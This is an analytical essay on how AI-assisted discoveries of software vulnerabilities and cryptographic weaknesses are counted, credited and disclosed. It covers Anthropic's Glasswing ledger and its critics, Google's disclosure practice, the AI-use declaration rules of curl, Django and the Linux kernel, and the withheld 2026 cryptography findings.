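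Hashes also can't show that a list is complete, because nobody can notice a commitment that a company never made. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November, about a fifth of the number of candidates. It listed 95 public CVE numbers, including only 11 of VulnCheck's 40. All 28 Firefox flaws were missing, as was the OpenSSL one.

People outside Anthropic also make discoveries with Claude. Garrity (2026), in *The First CVE Wave*, quotes the finder of a flaw in Apache's ActiveMQ, a messaging program, who described the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". Attackers have since exploited the flaw, which isn't on the ledger's list either. A record that a model's maker keeps of its own research will miss most of what its customers find.

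Commitments do make existing entries harder to remove. Anthropic promises to mark withdrawn entries rather than delete their hashes, so anyone with an old copy of the ledger could detect a deletion. The protection is weaker for entries that Anthropic withdraws before revealing them. Those show only the hash, a date and the word "withdrawn", and the public may never learn what they contained.

### VulnCheck's audit

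In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity (2026) found on 9 June that the ledger omitted CVE-2026-4747, the only flaw Anthropic had identified by CVE number when it launched Glasswing. The ledger showed 27 fixed flaws, while the dashboard counted 88 published advisories. Ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline with no details released, and another 168 would do so within a month. The entries also lacked CVSS metrics, the standard breakdown of a severity score.

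Anthropic updated the ledger again around the end of August. Garrity (2026) re-examined the figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, about five months after Glasswing began. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. The site's separate list of CVEs had 70 entries, while the main ledger gave CVE numbers for 82. The corresponding figures for GitHub advisories were 49 and 77. Garrity suspected that AI had helped to compile the ledger and that people had not reviewed it enough.

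Some of these gaps may have innocent causes. Anthropic waits after a patch before it reveals the details, so it could count a flaw as patched on the dashboard well before it marks the ledger entry as fixed. It also leaves an identifier off its lists until the issuing authority has published the record. Neither practice obviously explains why two lists on the same site disagree so much about GitHub advisories. According to EconoTimes, the gap between patched and fixed had widened by 2 November, with 629 flaws listed as patched on the dashboard and 217 as fixed in the ledger.

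Garrity also objected to the timing. The ledger had received only two bulk updates by early September, so the date on which Anthropic supposedly revealed a finding often wasn't the date the public could first read about it. Eighteen of the revealed findings had been patched before Anthropic reported them. Maintainers may have fixed some of these flaws on their own, or another researcher may have found them first, as when Aisle found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. Such discoveries show that the model can find real flaws, but counting them as new would exaggerate what it added.

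Garrity's argument against Anthropic's true-positive rate is weaker. Garrity doubted that 91.4% of reviewed findings were true positives, as Anthropic then reported, because the ledger held more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. But Anthropic withdraws an entry even when someone has only edited its details, since the edited text gets a new hash. It also counts duplicates as true positives, along with real bugs that maintainers will probably never fix. This generous definition partly explains the high percentage, which doesn't measure how useful the findings are to maintainers.

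In October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports. The November dashboard showed 3,225, and the ledger listed 1,654 entries as duplicates. Anthropic explained that many of its reported findings described the same bug as another finding, so it had stopped counting them. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but anyone who had used the October figure to measure Claude's output would have overstated it by roughly half.

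### How severe the flaws are

Anthropic had promoted Glasswing with counts of high-severity flaws, so the severity ratings matter as much as the totals. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%, among findings that both had rated.

Anthropic attributes these disagreements to project-specific rules that maintainers apply and Claude cannot see when it rates a flaw. It generally accepts the maintainer's view. This is partly reasonable, because a flaw in a component that outsiders can't reach may be trivial in one program and disastrous in another. But the people who know the program are better judges of that danger, and any bias in Claude's ratings directly affects headlines about thousands of severe flaws.

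The dashboard instead compares Claude's severity ratings with those of the outside firms, and the results are much better. The two agreed exactly on 88.0% of 1,868 findings. Of the 1,430 findings that Claude rated critical or high, the firms also rated 1,373 (96%) critical or high. They were stricter about the critical rating itself, agreeing with only 170 of the 302 that Claude gave.

That comparison probably makes Claude's severity ratings look more accurate than they are. It covers only findings in the ledger, and Anthropic prioritizes reporting critical and high ones, so a finding that the firms had downgraded was less likely to be included. In May, Anthropic published results for all 1,752 high or critical candidates that people had assessed by then. The assessors, mostly the outside firms, had confirmed 62.4% as high or critical, or about 69% excluding false positives. Claude's ratings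 may have improved since, but selection probably explains much of the difference.

### Credit as marketing

Maintainers' accounts offer another check. Stenberg (2026) leads development of curl, a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations, and describes a scan of it in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. The scan report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl security team concluded that three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg called the excitement about Mythos "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

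Stenberg acknowledges that a single program can't settle how good a model is. Curl is unusually well tested, and other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes there over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier bugs were gone. He also praised the report's explanations of about twenty other bugs, which included hardly any false positives. Still, the case shows that "confirmed" can mean only that the model was confident, and that the number of confirmed vulnerabilities can fall by four-fifths when the software's maintainers check them.

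In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Schneier (2026) complained that there was "something fishy about the data", with so many flaws and so few patches, and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it. He also wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models did, but supporting that claim would require the same unpublished data. A June review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, noted other sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a catastrophe.

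Anthropic and VulnCheck have commercial reasons for the positions they take. Anthropic sells access to Claude, including a product that scans customers' code, and in November it was marketing shares to investors before a stock-market listing. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, ends its posts by inviting readers to try its products, and gains attention from criticising a famous project. Anyone can repeat VulnCheck's counts from public pages, but outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's count of candidates.

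Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered Garrity directly, but some of the criticisms no longer apply. CVE-2026-4747 is now on the list, entries link to CVE records and advisories, and Anthropic updated the list in early October and early November. It has also begun to explain changes between updates, including the duplicates and a switch from Pacific Time that moved some dates by a day. The main list still omits the model's name and the CVSS breakdowns that Garrity requested.

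Anthropic publishes the ledger voluntarily. It chose the fields, definitions and timetable, and could stop at any time. Outsiders have been able to find mistakes in the ledger because it is public. If companies conclude from Anthropic's experience that publishing numbers mainly attracts criticism, fewer will do it without a rule that also applies to their competitors.

### Google names the product and withholds the rest

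Google publishes different information early. Its Project Zero team looks for flaws in other companies' products and gives vendors 90 days to fix each one, plus 30 days for users to install the patch. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial policy called Reporting Transparency, under which Google publishes the vendor or project, the affected product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. The trial includes Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Project Zero and Google DeepMind.

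Willis wanted to help companies that build on other people's software. A phone maker, for example, may use a chip supplier's code and not know that a repair is coming. The early notice contains no technical details, and Willis argued that it would not help attackers, since everyone knows that complex software contains flaws. That argument has become harder to rely on, because if models can search a program quickly and cheaply, an attacker can use the name of a product with a serious unrepaired flaw to decide where to point one. Google was still publishing the names in November 2026.

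The two approaches differ in what outsiders can do with them:

| | Anthropic's ledger | Google's Reporting Transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Public soon after the report | Hash, status, severity ratings, discovery date | Vendor, product, report date, deadline |
| Companies that use the software can prepare | No, because the project's name is secret | Yes |
| Readers can check that the text has not changed | Yes, once Anthropic reveals it | No |
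| Planned timing | Bulk updates, recently about monthly | Notice within about a week, page updated weekly |
| Sign that AI found the flaw | All entries come from Claude, but the model is not named | Big Sleep has its own tracker |

Each entry in Google's list names the vendor, so the vendor can contradict a false one straight away, but nobody outside Anthropic can contradict a hash in its ledger until Anthropic reveals what the hash stands for.

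Google shows that AI made a discovery by keeping Big Sleep's reports in a separate tracker. Google's *A summer of security* directs readers there for all of the agent's publicly disclosed findings. According to a Google spokesperson quoted by Dataconomy (2025), the agent finds and reproduces each flaw without human intervention, and a human expert checks it before Google sends the report. This short provenance statement covers a whole class of discoveries and is more informative than any of the 40 credit lines that VulnCheck found.

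Outside that tracker, readers again have to guess whether AI helped find a flaw. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2026), the live table for the team's other findings, listed nine flaws reported to Apple on 30 October alone. It has no column for AI use. Project Zero's staff may have found the nine flaws with AI tools, by hand or with older automated methods.

### Counting flaws without any credit

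Epoch AI's analysis of CVE records does not use credit information, so missing credits do not affect it. It counts the high- and critical-severity flaws reported by 21 well-known organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Linux and Mozilla, which Epoch AI chose to keep out unreliable submissions. In June 2026, two months after the Mythos announcement, the count was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before the announcement. A later version from Epoch AI (2026) gives about 1,550 for June and describes it as more than three times the earlier record.

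A major advantage of this measure is that nobody has to declare anything, so a company can't avoid it by leaving a credit field empty or improve its result by adding its model's name.

The count doesn't measure how much of the rise is due to AI, though. Epoch AI thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of it, but notes that more people may also have been looking for bugs. Its figures omit undisclosed flaws, including most of those Glasswing found. Grouping several flaws in one record, a practice the CVE board wants to stop, would also lower the total.

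Garrity's survey of individual suppliers in *The First CVE Wave* gives some evidence of the cause. By May, Chrome's CVE count for the year had risen 563% and Mozilla's 157%. GitHub, which issues CVE numbers for many open-source projects, was up 476%, and its staff said no single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the volume. That pattern fits a tool that many people now use, not one company's campaign. Garrity still warned against attributing the whole increase to AI, and suspected but could not confirm that Chrome's came from some combination of Mythos and Google's own models.

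For that reason, Epoch AI's measure shows what is happening to software better than it shows what a particular model can do. Credit data can answer some questions that totals can't, such as whether attackers exploit AI-discovered flaws more often than others. Garrity (2026) studied that question in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, Garrity attributed 1,061 CVEs to AI-assisted discovery, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, roughly the rate for all vulnerabilities. Only 126 published CVEs came from Glasswing, while Anthropic was reporting more than 23,000 findings.

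Anthropic calls disclosed vulnerabilities a "lagging indicator" of what models can do, so anyone who wants to know about a model before its discoveries become public has to test it. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on hacking puzzles and significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. Testers need the company's cooperation, or a law that compels it, but they can run the same tasks on every model and compare the scores.

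## Open-source projects that require reporters to declare AI use

Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to decide whether a report of a serious flaw in their software is worth an afternoon's work. They seldom need to measure what an AI model can do. Several projects have required reporters to say whether AI was involved. The projects' experience since 2025 is some of the best evidence on whether this disclosure helps the person who has to act on a discovery.

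### What the rules require

curl's guide for contributors covers security reports, as does the policy of Django, a framework for building websites, which Socket's *Django Joins curl in Pushing Back on AI Slop Security Reports* describes. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, applied its rule to patches, which are proposed changes to the code. The duty appeared in Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, and a 2026 amendment to the kernel's guide for submitters, *docs*, set out the consequences of ignoring it.

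| Rule | What people must declare | Who answers for errors | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl, security reports | Anyone who asked an AI tool to find problems "must make sure to reveal this fact" | The reporter, who must double-check the findings first | "We ban users immediately who submit made up fake reports" |
| Django, security reports | Any use of AI tools | The reporter, who must verify that the report is accurate | The team closes apparently unverified AI output "without response" |
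| Linux kernel, patches (until October 2026) | "any sort of advanced coding tool" used to create the patch | The person who signs off the patch, who takes "full responsibility" | "Failure to do so may impede the acceptance of your work" |

The curl and Django rules state penalties for bad reports, but not for hiding AI use. Someone who reports a genuine flaw in curl without declaring that they found it with AI breaks the rule, but the guide sets no penalty for this. The kernel's rule did include a mild threat against people who left out the declaration. Sasha Levin, the developer who promised to write the rule after a 2025 meeting of maintainers, never committed to enforcing it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

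The New Stack reported in 2025 that HackerOne, a platform that handles bug reports and rewards for other organisations, accepts AI-assisted reports and holds them to the same standards as any others. In May 2025 curl, which then took its reports through HackerOne, added its own compulsory question about whether the reporter had used AI.

The kernel's declaration was the most detailed of these. Contributors had to add a line, or tag, to the description of each patch, and the documentation gave this example:

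```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

The tag lists the AI tool and the model version, followed by Coccinelle and Sparse, two conventional programs for analysing code. It is more precise than any of the CVE credits that VulnCheck collected. But it doesn't distinguish an AI that found a bug from one that wrote the fix, so counting the tags would not give the number of AI-made discoveries.

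Curl and the kernel can both hold a person responsible for a contribution without a declaration of AI use. A curl contributor is responsible for a proposed change until the maintainers merge it. The kernel's documentation forbids AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the right to submit the code, so a person must add it. That person is responsible for reviewing all the AI's code and for any mistakes in it.

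### The end of curl's bug bounty

In autumn 2023, the day before the curl project published details of a serious flaw, someone reported through HackerOne that the details had already leaked. Nothing had leaked, and the report mixed up facts from older problems. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, explained in the blog post *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (2024) that the report was easier to recognise as false because the reporter mentioned using Bard, Google's chatbot at the time.

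By May 2025 Stenberg was comparing the flood of such reports to a denial-of-service attack, and said that curl had not yet received a valid security report made with AI's help. He added the question on HackerOne and, on 12 May, proposed a written policy in *AI guidelines* (2025), a message to the project's mailing list.

Poor AI-generated reports kept arriving, and in early 2026 curl stopped paying for bug reports. According to the summary of Stenberg's talk *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, it did so because the team could no longer keep up with the volume. The AI-generated reports described functions that didn't exist and raised false alarms about ordinary ones. Many were long and elaborate, and someone had to check each claim by hand.

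Requiring reporters to declare AI use could not have saved curl's team much work, because the team investigates every security report as a priority. A "yes" led to further questions, and a "no" did not prove that the reporter had not used AI. Ending bug bounty payments at least removed the financial incentive to submit unchecked chatbot output.

Other people's use of AI produced hundreds of fixes in curl, by Stenberg's count, over a period that included the bounty's last months. Honest reporters would have answered "yes" to "did you use AI?" both for the reports that overwhelmed the team and for the findings that led to those fixes.

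Stenberg's later assessments of AI were more favourable, though still mixed. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities as confirmed, of which one was real. In *A human in control* (June 2026), Stenberg wrote that AI review bots, which comment on proposed changes, can often find another issue or two after human reviewers have run out of objections. Some of the comments are wrong, but most are worth acting on. The team can easily dismiss a bad comment because it concerns a change they are already examining, whereas a false vulnerability report from a stranger starts a new investigation.

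### Several finders on the same day

The kernel's security team, by contrast, received many AI findings that were real but not new. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, called the private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to PC Gamer's *The continued flood of AI reports*. He warned reporters that somebody else had probably found the same bug, and asked them to add value by writing a patch.

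New rules for reporting kernel bugs took effect that month. Lusk quotes one in *The Linux kernel wanted to be a CNA*, which says that anyone who finds a bug with AI "must treat it as public". The security team had found that several researchers tend to discover the same bug with AI, often on the same day, so the usual private report achieves little. Under the rules, reporters should also test a program that triggers the bug, but share it only if a maintainer asks, presumably because attackers can read the public list too.

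The strongest practical reason for recording AI use in a bug report is that it gives the maintainer some indication of how many other people are about to find the same flaw. Even a perfect demonstration of the flaw doesn't provide that information.

It is a rough indication, though. Bugs found with a cheap, widely available model are likely to turn up again soon. When only a few companies can use a model, competitors are less likely to be looking at the same code on the same day, and Anthropic's disclosure window is based on the assumption that secrecy still helps. Maintainers would therefore learn more from the model's name than from a bare "yes". The kernel's May rule covers all AI assistance alike.

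### What a working demonstration can settle

More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the CVE Program's forum on 30 July 2026. Many participants complained about duplicate reports as well as the number of reports. Ken Williams of the chip and software company Broadcom said organisations sometimes find a flaw internally and then receive a report of it from an outsider months later. In a survey during the event, several participants said obviously careless AI reports were disappearing, and reports now often looked professional even when they were wrong.

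Maintainers could once spot many AI-written reports by their style, and a reporter's admission only confirmed it. When reports are polished, maintainers have to test whether the claimed flaw is real. Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation and Stig Palmquist of CPAN, an archive of software for the Perl language, both asked reporters to supply a proof of concept (a demonstration that triggers the flaw), tests and a proposed patch. Palmquist also wanted reports to be short, because a legitimate finding can get lost in a long AI-generated one.

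It hardly matters whether a person or a model found a bug if the maintainer can run a test that fails on the current code and passes with the patch. The November 2026 version of the Linux kernel documentation takes this approach. It tells AI assistants to try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, to write a fix ("This part is not optional"), and to check that the fix works. They must also state explicitly if they couldn't build or test the fix, or couldn't produce a reproducer. Maintainers can act directly on this kind of declaration because it identifies what remains unchecked.

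Evidence still takes time to check. Survey respondents said AI had created new work, including validating AI-generated proofs of concept, exploit claims and patches. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA described AI-assisted reports that contained fabricated evidence. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, is developing MINT, a tool that checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist before a person reads it. It would catch the invented functions in many of the bad reports sent to curl, without anyone asking whether AI wrote the reports.

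A working demonstration of a bug can also be irrelevant to security. In *not a security issue* (2026), an AI scanner found that a long enough chain of form entries would crash curl, and demonstrated this with a configuration file of 150,000 lines. It then checked curl's published list of what doesn't count as a vulnerability, noted that an attacker would need to control the user's own settings, and filed the crash as an ordinary bug. The list saved the maintainers more time than the crash report or any label could have.

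Patches are a harder case, because code can pass its tests and still be wrong. Lusk, an independent security researcher, reproduced a kernel bug, tested a fix against it, and submitted the fix with a cover letter that named the AI agents and their roles. Within about a day, an AI review bot on the kernel's infrastructure found a subtle error in the fix that could have created a new memory flaw.

Torvalds had a similar experience in October with a patch written by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), Torvalds said that the AI wrote the implementation, the tests and the first documentation, and that he ran the benchmarks himself. One synthetic benchmark ran 23 times faster. Reviewers then found a race condition, an error that appears only when operations happen in a particular order.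 Benchmarks often miss such errors, so a reviewer has reason to ask how the author produced the code, even when the results look excellent.

### The argument over the kernel's tag

In July 2026 the kernel developer Jeff Layton proposed removing the tag, in a mailing-list thread called *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*. He argued that not everyone used it, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody had explained why the project was collecting the information. He asked whether maintainers should give a labelled patch extra review or perhaps ignore it.

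Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, replied that he had no interest in statistics and wanted a signal to help him decide "how do I review this patch". He didn't care if contributors made up a model name, and if they lied about using AI, "well, that's on them". Laurent Pinchart, another developer, used the information to decide how to review a patch and what priority to give it, and didn't mind whether it came in a tag or in prose.

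Pinchart's answer also explains why a contributor might hide AI use, because if a label can lower a patch's priority, people who comply may wait longer than people who don't. According to PC Gamer's *There is zero point in talking about AI slop*, Torvalds had already argued that people who submit careless AI work were never going to label it. If so, most labels would come from conscientious contributors, and a maintainer who distrusted labelled patches would penalise them rather than the careless ones.

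Not declaring AI use can also hurt reporters. curl's guide advises people who use AI to translate their reports to consider saying so, because maintainers may otherwise mistake the robotic tone for a sign of a worthless AI report. Declaring AI use can therefore protect people whose writing would arouse suspicion anyway, but it does much less for those whose AI use nobody would notice.

Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports figures that Levin produced in October on the tag's use. About 10% of the 18,533 changes in the forthcoming Linux 7.3 carried it, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the requirement, and others left the tag out deliberately.

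That is documented hiding, but nobody knows how much of it there was, because the count doesn't separate ignorance from concealment and there is no reliable figure for how many of the untagged patches involved AI. The count also doesn't establish that people feared a worse reception, since some may have objected to advertising a company's product. Lusk admits to leaving an AI-use statement out of an earlier report and lists the omission as one of six process failures, which sounds more like carelessness than strategy.

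At least one kernel maintainer was stripping out AI-use tags before accepting patches, according to Corbet (2026), who looks after the kernel's documentation. He mentioned this when he circulated a plan to shorten the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", which would have removed both the advertising and the model's name. Corbet had earlier said that developers could use the name to trace affected code if a court ruled against a particular model over copyright, or if a model turned out to make a particular kind of security mistake. He would not predict whether either use would prove valuable.

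David Hildenbrand approved the shorter tag but doubted how useful any version was. Hildenbrand (2026) wrote that in his daily work it helped "not much". He couldn't tell from a missing tag whether the author had used AI, and a tag that was present didn't show how they had used it, which was what he cared about. It was also unclear how much AI help made a tag necessary. Someone in the thread asked where to draw the line between a patch that a model wrote from a single request and one that a person had carefully reviewed.

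Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested listing the tasks, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]", and found it easy to teach an AI agent to add the list itself. One of his examples included "triage", which comes close to recording the AI's part in finding or assessing a bug. His proposal would have answered Hildenbrand's main complaint and reached some of the contributors who didn't know about the rule. It would not have stopped people from hiding their AI use, since they could tell the agent to leave the list out.

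At a summit in Prague on 8 October, the maintainers decided to drop the tag. Kroah-Hartman now supported its removal. Pinchart still wanted clear expectations about AI use, even if some people ignored them. Torvalds replied that developers should understand what they were doing whatever tools they used. By November, the kernel's instructions for AI assistants no longer included the section on the tag. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reported both the decision and the kernel's use of Meta's AI to review code.

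LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that if the kernel gets worse, nobody will be able to tell easily whether AI-generated code caused it. Steve Rostedt made a similar case for recording tools in the original debate, which LWN, a news site for Linux developers, covered in 2025. The concern is fair, but a tag on a tenth of the changes was already a poor basis for investigating this. Comparing tagged with untagged code would have meant comparing contributors who declared AI use with everyone else, whether or not they used AI.

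The maintainers still want to know how contributors made their patches. According to the LWN report that LPAR quotes, they agreed that contributors should put this information in the cover letter, which introduces a set of patches, and not in the changelog. A separate kernel document on generated content, which Pinchart (2026) had pointed to in July, remains in force and asks contributors to declare tools that generate code.

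Contributors can explain in a cover letter that AI found the bug and a person wrote the fix, which the tag could not express. But the kernel's version history doesn't normally include cover letters, and a single patch often has none. Anyone who later wants to know which kernel bugs AI found will have to search the mailing-list archives.

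## AI findings in cryptography that are withheld from the public

A software maker can patch a flaw in a program, and whoever found it can then usually publish the details. A mathematical weakness in an encryption algorithm is harder to handle, because it affects every product that uses the algorithm, and replacing an algorithm across the internet takes years.

In 2026, researchers working with AI models found weaknesses of this kind both in a scheme not yet in use and in cryptography that now protects the internet. Anthropic published the finding about the unused scheme almost in full. Anthropic and OpenAI have revealed little about the weaknesses in the cryptography in use, except that they found them while testing AI models. By contrast, readers of a CVE record can usually learn what the flaw is but not whether AI found it.

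### HAWK, published with its history

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of checking that a message comes from its apparent sender. Its designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of today's signature schemes if anyone builds a large enough one. NIST, the US standards agency, asked for new schemes of this kind in 2022, and HAWK survived two years of expert review.

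On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that halves HAWK's effective key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but restoring their intended strength would have required doubling the key size, which would have removed much of HAWK's appeal. HAWK's designers withdrew it on 29 July, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

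Anthropic's account of the discovery gives far more detail than any CVE credit:

- Claude Mythos Preview did the work as a group of cooperating agents, which could use mathematical software and published papers.
- One Anthropic researcher supervised. This person had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in HAWK's branch of cryptography, and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.
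- Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage.
- Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June. In July it published a paper and demonstration code, and posted the finding to NIST's public mailing list at the same time.

The same post reports a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, and includes the researcher's prompts, typing errors and all. The introduction says Claude discovered the attack "fully autonomously". But Claude at first insisted that no improvement was possible, and the researcher had to push it to look for new ideas and later stop it from switching to an easier target. People can reasonably disagree about whether that counts as full autonomy, and they can debate it only because Anthropic published the prompts. *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of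 Leiden researchers* (2026), from Leiden University, where some of HAWK's designers work, says Claude "helped" to discover the HAWK attack, while Anthropic describes its two results as found "mostly autonomously".

Outsiders could assess the work quickly. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, published *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) a day later and judged the two results very different in quality. Publication put no users at risk because nobody had deployed HAWK. Anthropic ended its post by asking how researchers should react if a model found a weakness that immediately affected real systems.

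### The announcements of December 2026

In late November, rumours spread online that AI companies had learned to break encryption. Otto (2026) reported on 29 November, in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, that there was no public evidence of a practical break. The next day Anthropic published theoretical results on lattices, the mathematics behind most of the new "post-quantum" standards meant to resist quantum computers.

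On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and breaks other countries' codes, urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move faster to the post-quantum standards. In a statement, the NSA and two other agencies explained that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but did not name the companies or the algorithms. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

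Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves on 5 December. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI both posted the text of a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, which can be set against the July post:

| | HAWK attack (July) | Findings in cryptography in use (December) |
|---|---|---|
| What is weak | HAWK, with figures for the loss of strength | "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" |
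| Model | Claude Mythos Preview | "unreleased models" |
| Human part | One researcher, whose background and advice Anthropic described | Not described |
| Time and cost | About 60 hours, about $100,000 | Not given |
| When | Designers told in June, public in July | "In recent months"; exact dates withheld |
| Method | Paper and demonstration code | Withheld |
| Who can check it | Anyone who runs the code | Governments and whoever else has access |

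The joint statement is vague even about what the AI contributed. It credits "researchers" with finding the weaknesses while testing models. Most readers will conclude that the models found them, which is very likely right, but the wording would also fit a researcher who had the main idea and used a model to work it out.

Different groups learned different things:

| Group | What it learned |
|---|---|
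| The public | Two companies separately found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography now in use. The post-quantum standards don't share them, and officials see no immediate threat. |
| The US government | The companies reported the weaknesses "promptly" and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. |
| The British government | Its cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels, and considers it new and valid. |
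| Some technology companies | Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, received a briefing. Its chief executive says he can't yet give all the details. |
| Other researchers | They have the public statements, the official guidance and whatever they can infer. |

*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed the finding. He declined to identify the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

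### What secrecy protects

Anthropic's 90-day window for software flaws would be far too short for cryptographic findings. Britain's timetable calls for the highest-priority systems to move to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, an executive order of June 2026 gave US agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines for the most valuable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have strong reasons to hurry, plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

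Even a completed migration to new encryption doesn't protect old messages that someone has copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Once somebody publishes a practical method for breaking the old encryption, anyone with stored copies could read them.

Just announcing that a weakness exists helps attackers a little. Claude nearly gave up on AES because it assumed that such a heavily studied cipher had no improvement left to find. A hostile team that knows a weakness exists has less reason to give up, and knowing that AI models were involved suggests how to search. That is a reason to say little about the method, but it also means that the companies had already revealed something useful to attackers by announcing the finding.

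It is unclear how long secrecy will keep others from finding these weaknesses. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, and they note in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. The Linux kernel's security team stopped treating bugs found with AI as secret because several researchers tended to find the same one at once. That comparison is loose, since finding cryptographic weaknesses of this sort appears to require models that the public can't yet use. Knowing the interval between the two companies' discoveries would help outsiders estimate how soon a third team might succeed, but the companies have withheld the dates.

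### What secrecy cost

The NSA issued its warning two days after Anthropic published its lattice results, and reporters couldn't tell whether the two were related. Whitehouse said on 3 December that the new discovery was "not in the same ballpark", and the companies confirmed on 5 December that it was unrelated to the lattice results. Confirming this in one sentence on 2 December would have prevented three days of confusion without helping attackers.

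NIST, which sets the civilian standards, gave little further information in its statement of 3 December (NIST, 2026), which Soghoian (2026) summarises in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. NIST named no algorithms, and its assurance about the post-quantum standards seems to refer only to the published lattice work. Soghoian, who writes on privacy and security, understands that the experts who know about the withheld findings have promised secrecy and risk losing access if they speak.

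Amid the guesswork, Bitcoin plunged and shares in cybersecurity firms soared. A US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (*The world is not ending*, 2026) that people didn't need to hoard food. Soghoian worries that organisations will rush the upgrade and bring down important systems. Some of the alarm probably helped the government, since the NSA wants people to move faster. But an operator who doesn't know which algorithm is weak can't decide which system to upgrade first.

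The official advice also gave clues about the secret findings. NSA guidance listed encryption methods that operators of sensitive networks should find and remove. None is currently approved for those networks, and the guidance doesn't describe any of them as weakened. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, nevertheless inferred from the guidance that a widely used kind of elliptic-curve cryptography was the likely problem. Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA, also widely used in web encryption, were affected. The Financial Times then reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (Bloomingbit, 2026).

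No official source has confirmed any of this. If Valsorda is right, foreign intelligence agencies could have drawn the same conclusion the same day, while most ordinary users of the algorithm would not have read the analysis.

The public doesn't know how serious the weaknesses are either. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that neither the companies nor the government has explained whether the weaknesses merely undermine the mathematical assumptions behind an algorithm or defeat it completely. Cryptographers call a scheme "broken" when an attack beats its promised strength, even if the attack is impractical, which is not how most people understand the word. HAWK's larger versions were broken in this sense.

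### Four ways to report a dangerous finding

A mandate could require an immediate public statement that AI found a weakness. This would help people monitor AI capabilities by revealing that unreleased models can do this kind of work. The statement would be a crude measure unless it also covered what people contributed and what the work cost. The July post shows that both can be described without explaining an attack. Companies may have reasons to withhold the exact cost, since a rival state could learn from it how affordable the search is. A broad grade, such as whether experts in the field had to guide the model, would reveal much less.

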